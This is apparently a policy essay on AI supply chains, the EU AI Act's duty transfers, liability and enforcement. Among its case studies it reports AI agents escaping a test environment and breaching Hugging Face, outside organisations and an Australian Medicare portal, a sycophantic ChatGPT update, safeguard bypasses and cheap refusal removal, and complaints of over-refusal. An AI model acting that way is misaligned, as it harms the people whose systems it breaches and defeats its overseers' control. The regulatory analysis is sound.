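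Research on whether patients can rely on chatbots is already dated. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 24 studies of health information for patients and found that the models did well on general topics and worse on specialised ones, often with unreliable citations. All 24 studies tested versions of ChatGPT, and the search ended in spring 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed.

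When there is no deployer, only the company that runs the chatbot can see what people use it for. It could count how many users ask for triage, check a sample of the answers, and direct people with dangerous symptoms to emergency care. State attorneys general have begun to use consumer law against such companies, though only after the harm has happened. When a person runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company can see how they use it.

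## When a model changes hands

A duty to fix a fault or stop a dangerous use achieves little if the organisation that owes it no longer controls the model. Whether it still does depends on how the model reached its users. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has a full copy of it, while a hospital clerk using an AI note-taker may have only a login to a server in another country.

### Four kinds of transfer

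A developer keeps the most control over a model when it sells access through its own servers. Customers send their requests over the internet, and the developer can read them where contracts and privacy law allow. It can also change the model at short notice and cut off one customer or all of them. Customers can go back to an earlier version only if the developer keeps it running.

When a modifier retrains a model, either the developer or the modifier can end up holding the new version. Some developers retrain a model on a customer's data and keep the altered version on their own machines, so they lose very little control. The developer in the invented example instead licensed a copy to the modifier, which retrained it on doctors' notes. The developer can end the licence and sue, but it has to trust the modifier to delete the copy, and it can't see what doctors ask unless the contract allows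 it.

When a vendor resells a model inside its own product, the product carries the vendor's name, so a bank that buys a loan assistant may not know whose model answers its questions. A vendor that runs the software itself can watch how customers use it, add filters, or replace the model with another developer's. The original developer sees the requests as coming from the vendor and may not be able to tell which of the vendor's customers sent them.

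A developer that releases open weights gives up control of every copy people download. It can take down the download page and set stricter terms for the next version, but the earlier copies still work.

| Transfer | Who can see how people use the model | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the developer's servers | The developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once |
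| Retraining of a licensed copy | Whoever runs the retrained model | The modifier | The modifier; the developer only through its contract and the courts |
| Resale inside a product | The vendor, if it runs the software; the developer sees only the vendor's requests | The vendor changes the product, and whoever holds the model can change what lies beneath | The vendor, or whoever supplies the model to it |
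| Release of open weights | Whoever runs each copy | Anyone, for their own copy | Nobody, beyond their own copy |

A single model can go through several of these transfers. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, trained it further on code and sold the result inside Cursor as Composer 2. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, real supply chains are often far more complex than the fixed roles in the EU AI Act.

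### Updates from upstream

A vendor that rents a model can find its product behaving differently even though the vendor has changed nothing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person could easily delete the marks, but a product that fed the answers straight into another program would have stopped working.

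Developers do not always announce such changes. In April 2025 an update to the model behind ChatGPT made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began reversing it within days. The company later said it gave no advance notice because it expected the effect to be subtle. Updates can also help downstream users. A newer version of Whisper stopped inventing text in most of the recordings where the old one had done so. A hospital would want to know about either kind of change, because its test results may not hold for the new version.

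The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models treat anything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts, including updates, as part of the same model. EU law therefore requires the provider to keep its documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk, to keep assessing that risk. A vendor should be able to get up-to-date documents, but these rules do not obviously entitle it to a warning before an update. The FDA's proposed master file might cover updates, but it would be voluntary.

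### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

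Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and the calls began to fail at 9.59 pm Washington time. Anthropic had therefore taken less than five hours to withdraw the model, at least from this user. A car recall takes months or years to reach nearly every vehicle. The speed of Anthropic's withdrawal is the strongest practical argument for placing duties on a developer that hosts its own models.

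The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests of other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Many could find the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order deprived customers of a product while attackers could still get the same help from other models. The company also argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

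The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its new model at the administration's request.

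The consultancy Forrester judges in *Total Recall* that the shutdown probably did businesses little damage, because most had not yet built anything substantial on a model three days old. The same shutdown a year later could have stopped hospital and bank software in the middle of a working day. Critical-supplier regimes in finance exist for such interruptions, but they do not yet cover specialist AI developers.

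Falling back to another model is a less visible problem. When Willison's calls failed, the error message suggested an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A vendor that had switched automatically would have kept its product running on a model it might never have tested for the job. Since July, Fable 5 has also passed requests that its filter blocks to Opus 4.8, so two similar questions can get answers from different models. Anthropic tells the user when this happens, but a vendor's product would have to pass that notice on. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that the returned model was worse and refused basic biology questions. These complaints are not measurements, but they would give a medical vendor good reason to rerun its tests.

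### Chinese models inside American products

No government can switch off an open-weight model that companies have already downloaded. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They consider the models harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them, and build them into other products, without disclosing where they came from.

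The report's three case studies show that companies use Chinese models in varied ways. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families more than trivially, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that is embedded in a larger system might take six months.

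When Anysphere, Cursor's parent company, launched Composer 2, it did not tell customers that the product was built on a Chinese model. Cursor confirmed the origin in March 2026 after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Much of the demand for such models comes from their low price. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

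Nobody has a good measure of how widely open models are used. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on one such site, Hugging Face. But download counts don't show how much a model is used, since a student may download one and never open it, while another download may serve every Airbnb guest. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls adoption inherently hard to measure, because people can run open models on their own equipment.

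The chairs' worry about dependence on China applies more to future models than to those already in use. Beijing cannot switch off the copies on Airbnb's servers, so in this respect Airbnb is safer than Fable 5's customers were in June. But Airbnb could lose access to better versions, since some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and the report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting its best models abroad.

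Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. According to the report, doing this to the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the model's refusal rate on dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other parts inside a product. This would be useful whichever country a model came from. If the hospital and the bank each had such a list, someone investigating the dropped "not" could see that both products contained the same model. But the list would depend on vendors' honesty, and Composer 2 shows that a vendor may prefer not to mention its base model.

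### How Article 25 moves duties

The EU AI Act does not leave a system's duties with its first provider for good. European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
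- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but still has to help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendments, the article has specified that this help includes technical documents, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. If the hospital decided to use its note-taker for emergency triage, the vendor would have to tell it about the dropped "not", assuming the vendor knew.

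The vendor owes the new provider no help or documents if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This protects a small software company whose customer does something reckless. But every vendor of a cheap clerical tool has a reason to include that restriction, and the hospital would then have all the provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

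Article 25 also covers suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company whose model or components it uses, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This requirement seems hard to apply when a vendor downloads an open-weight model without contacting its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had no current commercial agreement with any Chinese developer.

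The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. These duties start when the other high-risk rules do.

### The one-third rule

Article 25 covers systems. For models, PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that when a vendor builds someone else's model into a product, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the vendor takes on those for the system. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a vendor that brings the model there takes on both sets of duties.

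The European Commission needed a way to decide when modifying a model creates a new one. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if its retraining uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, which depends on the case, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

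Suppose the invented developer trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The modifier would become a provider if it used more than 10^25 operations to modify it. Retraining the model on doctors' notes with 10^22 operations would take about 0.03% of the original training compute, and the modifier could repeat that work roughly a thousand times before reaching the threshold.

A modifier may not know how much computation went into training the original model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* describes fallback thresholds for this situation. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives them as a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. In the example, a modifier that did not know the original figure would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, much lower than the threshold that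 would apply if it knew.

A modifier that crosses the threshold usually only has to document its own changes and the data it added, and apply a copyright policy to both. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the figure, and its *General FAQ* still gives it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

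When the guidelines came out, few modifications seemed likely to use a third as much computation as training the original model. Composer 2 probably passed that threshold within eight months. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computation behind it came from Kimi. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the original, or nine times the threshold. Anysphere, Cursor's developer, would then be the provider in the EU if it sells Composer 2 there and if a model specialised in code counts as general-purpose.

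The rule has a good practical defence. If each of Qwen's 100,000 derivatives made somebody a provider, the AI Office would receive a huge number of documents, many of them about hobby projects. But computation is a poor guide to what retraining did to a model. The $4,400 job on Zhipu's model removed most of its refusals. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that sum buys 2,200 hours, or about 3 × 10^21 operations at 4 × 10^14 a second. That is about 1/3,000 of the threshold in the example. Compressing a model takes hardly any training computation, and it can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

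Because retraining is measured against the original, the largest models can also be retrained the most without notice. A modifier who used 4 × 10^22 operations would become the provider of a small model that took 10^23 to train, but would be far below the threshold for the invented developer's model, which is more likely to be capable of serious harm.

This leaves a gap around the retrained medical model. The developer has duties for the model it released, the modifier has none as a model provider, and the vendor has the high-risk duties only if the note-taker is a high-risk system. Opinion 28/2024 explains that the hospital must still check the model's origins under data protection law if the model contains personal data. That check looks for unlawful training and would not reveal that the word "not" had been dropped.

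A better trigger for safety duties would be the effect of the retraining, such as a large fall in the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. Whoever modifies the model would have to run a standard set of tests before and after retraining, which costs more than adding up the computation used, but a company that sells medical software could afford it.

### Whoever can prevent it most cheaply

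The idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that if this party bears the cost of an accident, it will pay for prevention whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Applied to AI, the argument would give each duty to the organisation that controls the relevant part, knows about the problem and can fix it at the lowest cost.

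These may be different organisations. Suppose the developer could train the dropped "not" out of its model for $2 million, or each vendor could add a check to its own product for $20,000. With 30 products, the vendors' checks would cost $600,000 in total, so it would be wasteful to make the developer act. With 500 products, they would cost $10 million, so the developer should act. The two methods cost the same at 100 products. But the hospital that saw the faulty note doesn't know how many other products use the model, and the developer has a better idea of the number but hasn't seen the note.

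A sensible division of responsibility would therefore include a duty to pass information on. Deployers would report errors to vendors, and vendors to the developer, which would have to warn its other customers. The developer would also give notice before changing a model that other companies' products rely on. Once a developer releases open weights, it can fix problems only in later versions, which everyone who has a copy must choose to install. Prevention is easiest before release, so testing duties on open-weight developers should apply then.

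The usual objection is that dividing the duties lets each party blame the next. After a patient's allergic reaction, the vendor could blame the model, the developer could blame the retraining, and the modifier could say a doctor should have read the note. Article 25 gives vendors an approved way to shift blame, through the sentence that forbids high-risk uses. The makers of AlienChat also tried to shift blame, but the Shanghai court convicted them.

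Banking law addresses this objection by holding one organisation responsible whatever its suppliers did. That works when the organisation can refuse to buy from a supplier that withholds information. A large bank often can, but a ten-person vendor of medical software has little hope of getting test results from a developer with millions of customers. If only the vendor is responsible, the developer has less reason to fix the fault.

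The opposite solution is to make several companies jointly answerable to the injured person and let them divide the compensation among themselves. Each company then has a reason to check the others, and the injured person does not have to work out whose fault it was.

### Liability after the harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this second approach. It applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 law. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anybody was careless. The new version states that software, including AI systems, is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet.

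In the penicillin example, the patient could claim against the vendor as the manufacturer of the note-taker, and probably also against the developer, because the directive covers manufacturers of defective components. Companies liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it, and a contract cannot remove the patient's rights.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and increases the risk. A modifier that used 10^22 operations could therefore have no duties as a model provider under the AI Act's one-third rule and still be liable for the patient's injury. It could defend itself by proving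 that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. This is easy to show for a car door but difficult for a language model, because retraining can alter parameters throughout.

A kettle manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the kettle had no defect when it left the factory. A software company cannot use this defence for a defect caused by an update, or by a missing safety update, if it controlled the updates. A developer that hosts its model therefore remains exposed to liability for as long as it can change the model.

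The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A vendor that uses a free model may therefore have no developer to share the cost of compensation with.

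The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. If the dispatch assistant sends a taxi driver onto a closed bridge, the driver could claim for a broken arm but not for the police fine or for damage to a car used only for work. The loan applicant whom the bank refused by mistake could claim nothing under it.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped that applicant. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to cover claims based on fault, including claims against a deployer that used AI carelessly. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Without the directive,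 the applicant would have to sue under national law and, in many countries, prove both that the bank was careless and that its carelessness led to the refusal.

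## Which rules have caught failures, and which have missed them

A claim for compensation starts after the harm. Public authorities can step in sooner, and when they fail to, they usually lack one of three things:

- Power: no law lets the authority act. Texas had no permit to suspend when Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses.
- Information: the authority could act but does not know about the failure. California's DMV might never have heard that a Cruise taxi had dragged a woman along the road.
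- Staff: the authority knows and could act, but has too few people or too little expertise. The FAA relies on Boeing's own employees partly for this reason.

The remedy depends on what is missing. Legislators can create a missing power, and a duty to report incidents can supply missing information, but extra inspectors achieve nothing if they have no right to inspect.

### New York's law on hiring software

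New York City's Local Law 144 regulates deployers, specifically employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023 they have had to commission an independent bias audit of the software every year, post a summary of the audit on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the software. Most employers rent these tools, but the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere.

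The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires employers to publish the ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a person's conclusion. Each employer judges for itself whether it uses a tool in one of these ways, so two companies could use identical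 software and only one would need an audit.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for the resulting situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

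For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a disparity. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 30 people who had not stated their sex. If all 30 were women, the women's success rate would be 40 out of 130, and the ratio would drop from 0.8 to about 0.62.

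The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

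The department got its list of 32 companies from academics and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published an audit, so the review could not find employers that had failed to publish a required one.

The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. But it had written procedures and access to the city's technology experts and used neither for these reviews, so limited resources do not fully explain it. It is less clear whether the department also lacked the power to investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no such power, while Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells help with these audits, report that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Both could be right if the department may follow up leads but cannot make an employer reveal whether it uses a tool.

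The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why it gets so few complaints, to look for breaches that nobody has complained about, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. The first two would have done the most to close the information gap.

### The EU AI Office gets its powers

The EU gave developers duties a year before it gave anyone the power to enforce them. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office could only approach providers of general-purpose models informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. During that year, open-source providers such as Hugging Face published detailed summaries of their training data, while leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency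 rules on training data*. Anyone could see which summaries were missing, so a lack of information did not prevent enforcement.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two groups of requests. In the first, some developers of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name, had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. In the second, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal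 questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

A company that ignores a request can expect another, and then a fine. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The requests show that the new powers quickly changed the AI Office's behaviour, but they are not findings of a breach, and no fine had followed by early December.

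The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other people's models. If the note-taker's vendor traced the dropped "not" to the developer's model, it could report the error through one of these channels. The AI Office could then ask whether the developer had met its duty to inform the companies that build on its model.

The AI Office's hardest early cases concern AI agents that attacked other organisations during the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent formal requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

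Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). They probably disagree partly because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. If the exemption applies, the AI Office has no power over some of the most worrying behaviour that developers have reported. This doubt has not deterred the Commission so far. In early December it was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

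Staffing may be the next limit. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If all 40 worked only on following up with 30 companies, each company would get little more than one person.

### Countries without an authority

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on systems, including tools like the bank's loan assistant. Every member state was due to name its authorities by August 2025. According to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), the Commission's list of 7 September 2026 still showed several countries with no named authority and others whose choice was not final. The article, written by a consultant, gives no exact number. Even a named authority may not yet have the staff or budget to do much.

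The delay to the high-risk rules hides part of the problem, but the Act's bans and transparency duties already apply. In a country without an authority, someone who suspects a company of using banned AI may have nowhere to complain under the Act.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into it, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture and ask for a version in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

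Users and journalists reported the problem with Grok's images. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around 10 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

Three kinds of law in Europe covered the images:

- Online safety law. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk, prevented illegal content and protected children.
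- Platform law. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. One question was whether X had done so before it launched Grok's functions in the EU.
- Data protection law. A picture of an identifiable person is personal data even after somebody alters it. The British data protection authority opened investigations into X and its sister company xAI, which develops Grok, on 3 February, and the Irish authority began an inquiry into X's European subsidiary on 17 February.

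California's attorney general also demanded on 16 January that xAI stop producing and distributing such images.

Although many authorities were involved in the case, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where people share content with each other, and in the app a user talks only to the chatbot. Ofcom's power to investigate an image therefore depended on where the user made it, even though the model was the same. The British government promised in February to extend the law to chatbots.

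The AI Office had no power to compel xAI until August. EU legislators have since passed amendments banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Brinsa, the amendments also let the AI Office supervise AI systems that are part of a very large platform, such as Grok on X.

Before launch, none of the laws made X show an authority that the feature was safe. X changed it within about three weeks, under pressure from governments, journalists and users, and it's hard to tell which mattered most. The formal investigations have mainly established what the company should have done.

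### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

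The first problem was a lack of information. Australian privacy law requires an organisation that suffers a serious data breach to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected, but an agency cannot report an intrusion it has not detected. For three months, the government could not check what the agent had opened or whether the same weakness was still there.

Laws on developers would probably not have closed the gap. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the reports go to California. The EU was better placed in the Hugging Face case because, according to an earlier Euractiv story, OpenAI notified it of that hack under the AI Act. A country without such a law depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

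By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). But voluntary publication lets the developer decide what counts as an incident and when to tell the victim. A duty to tell a system's owner within days that an agent had entered it without permission would have helped Australia more than a threshold on training computation.

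### State attorneys general and ChatGPT

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026).

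State consumer laws ban unfair and deceptive business practices, whatever the product. An attorney general who uses them does not have to show that ChatGPT is a medical device or that its training passed 10^26 operations. The laws also apply when a chatbot has no deployer. Attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, so they may learn what the company knew about the risks.

However, as with device law, a company can reduce its exposure by promising less, though it may still have acted unfairly. The suits also came after the alleged harms, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Resolving the dispute in three years' time would do little for people who used the product in the meantime, beyond any compensation.

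### Scoring laws by what they cover

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book-length preprint, compares the text of six sets of rules. It divides an AI system into eight layers, from its source data to the actions it takes, and scores how far the rules reach each layer. A layer scores 0 if no provision reaches it, 1 if only voluntary guidance or an indirect rule does, 2 if a general duty does, and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty is aimed at it.

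| Rules | Source data | Model | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| India's data protection law | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| NIST frameworks (United States) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| China's AI and data rules | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| US federal and state law | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The table explaining the scores has no column for the sixth set of rules, an international standard for managing AI. Across all six sets, the average score is 2.3 for source data, 2.3 for models, 0.8 for actions and 0.3 for the agent layer, which covers matters such as who may delegate authority to the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that legislators wrote these rules for training data and model behaviour, and that no law requires authorisation for each action an agent takes.

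Some of the scores don't follow the paper's own scale. The frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, are voluntary, so they should score at most 1 on each of the eight layers. Instead they total 15 points, the most of the five sets of rules in the table and two more than the EU AI Act. Applying the scale strictly would cut that total to 8. The average across the five would fall from 2.4 to 2.0 for models but stay at 0.8 for actions, so the main finding still holds.

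The scores also depend on which laws are counted. The EU's scores cover only the AI Act and leave out the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which authorities used against Grok. The American score for models includes New York's hiring law, whose enforcement the Comptroller judged ineffective. The scores measure what rules cover on paper, and averaging them treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Darapaneni and colleagues present the scores as their own interpretation and explain their reasons so that others can revise them. Used that way, the scores are a reasonable guide to which powers are missing, and the Medicare breach fits the low score for actions. They cannot be used to identify gaps in information or staff.

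### Twelve cases compared

The next table sorts twelve cases by the four units of regulation. It follows these rules:

- A law belongs in the column for what it attaches to, whoever the defendant was. Consumer law counts as product law, because it turns on how a company describes and designs what it offers. For vehicles, the developer is the manufacturer as a company and the deployer is the operator.
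- "Acted" means that an authority used such a law in response to the failure, including by opening a formal investigation, however late.
- "Could act" means that an authority had such a power but is not known to have used it in a formal case.
- "None" means that no law attaching to that unit clearly covered the failure at the time.
- "Noticed first" leaves out the company responsible, which may have known earlier.

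| Case | Noticed first | Product | Deployer | Developer | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Crash investigators | Acted | None | Acted | None |
| Cruise taxi | Another public agency | Acted | Acted | None | None |
| Tesla Autopilot | Federal crash investigators | Acted | None | None | None |
| Waymo and school buses | Witnesses and a school district | Acted | Acted | None | None |
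| Whisper in clinics | Academics | None | Could act | None | Could act |
| "AI Doctor" app | Academics | Could act | None | None | None |
| ChatGPT's training data in Italy | The Italian authority | None | None | None | Acted |
| New York hiring software | Academics and campaigners | None | Could act | None | None |
| Grok's images | Users and journalists | Acted | Acted | None | Acted |
| AI agents' attacks on Hugging Face and others | Unclear | None | None | Acted, power disputed | None |
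| Medicare portal | Nobody known before September | None | None | None | Unclear |
| ChatGPT and users' safety | Users and their families | Acted | None | None | None |

Some marks are judgement calls. Waymo's mark under "deployer" rests on traffic citations, and New York's department looked at some audits but did not pursue most of what the Comptroller found.

These cases were chosen to illustrate the approaches, and all of them were noticed and written about. They can't be used to estimate failure rates, because they leave out failures that a law prevented and failures that nobody detected. The Whisper case, for example, can't show how often hospital oversight misses errors in AI-written notes, because nobody has counted how many AI note-takers are in use or how many of their notes are wrong. AI device recalls are left out because they are a large group with better statistics of their own.

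Most of the rows where a public body noticed the failure first involve a crash. Crashes are visible, and the law often requires companies to report them and an independent agency to investigate. A missing "not" in a medical record is harder to notice, and no one has to report it.

The developer column is nearly empty partly because the laws on developers are new. Most of these failures happened before California's law or the AI Office's powers took effect. Product law has existed for decades, and four of its six successes came from transport, where authorities could already order recalls or ground aircraft.

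## Repeated and conflicting duties

Several laws can apply to one AI tool, and companies often complain that they must prove the same thing twice. Two rules duplicate each other when they require the same evidence about the same fact and the second check finds nothing the first would miss. By that test, some checks that look repeated are useful. New York's Comptroller found many more potential problems in hiring audits than the city department had found when it reviewed them earlier.

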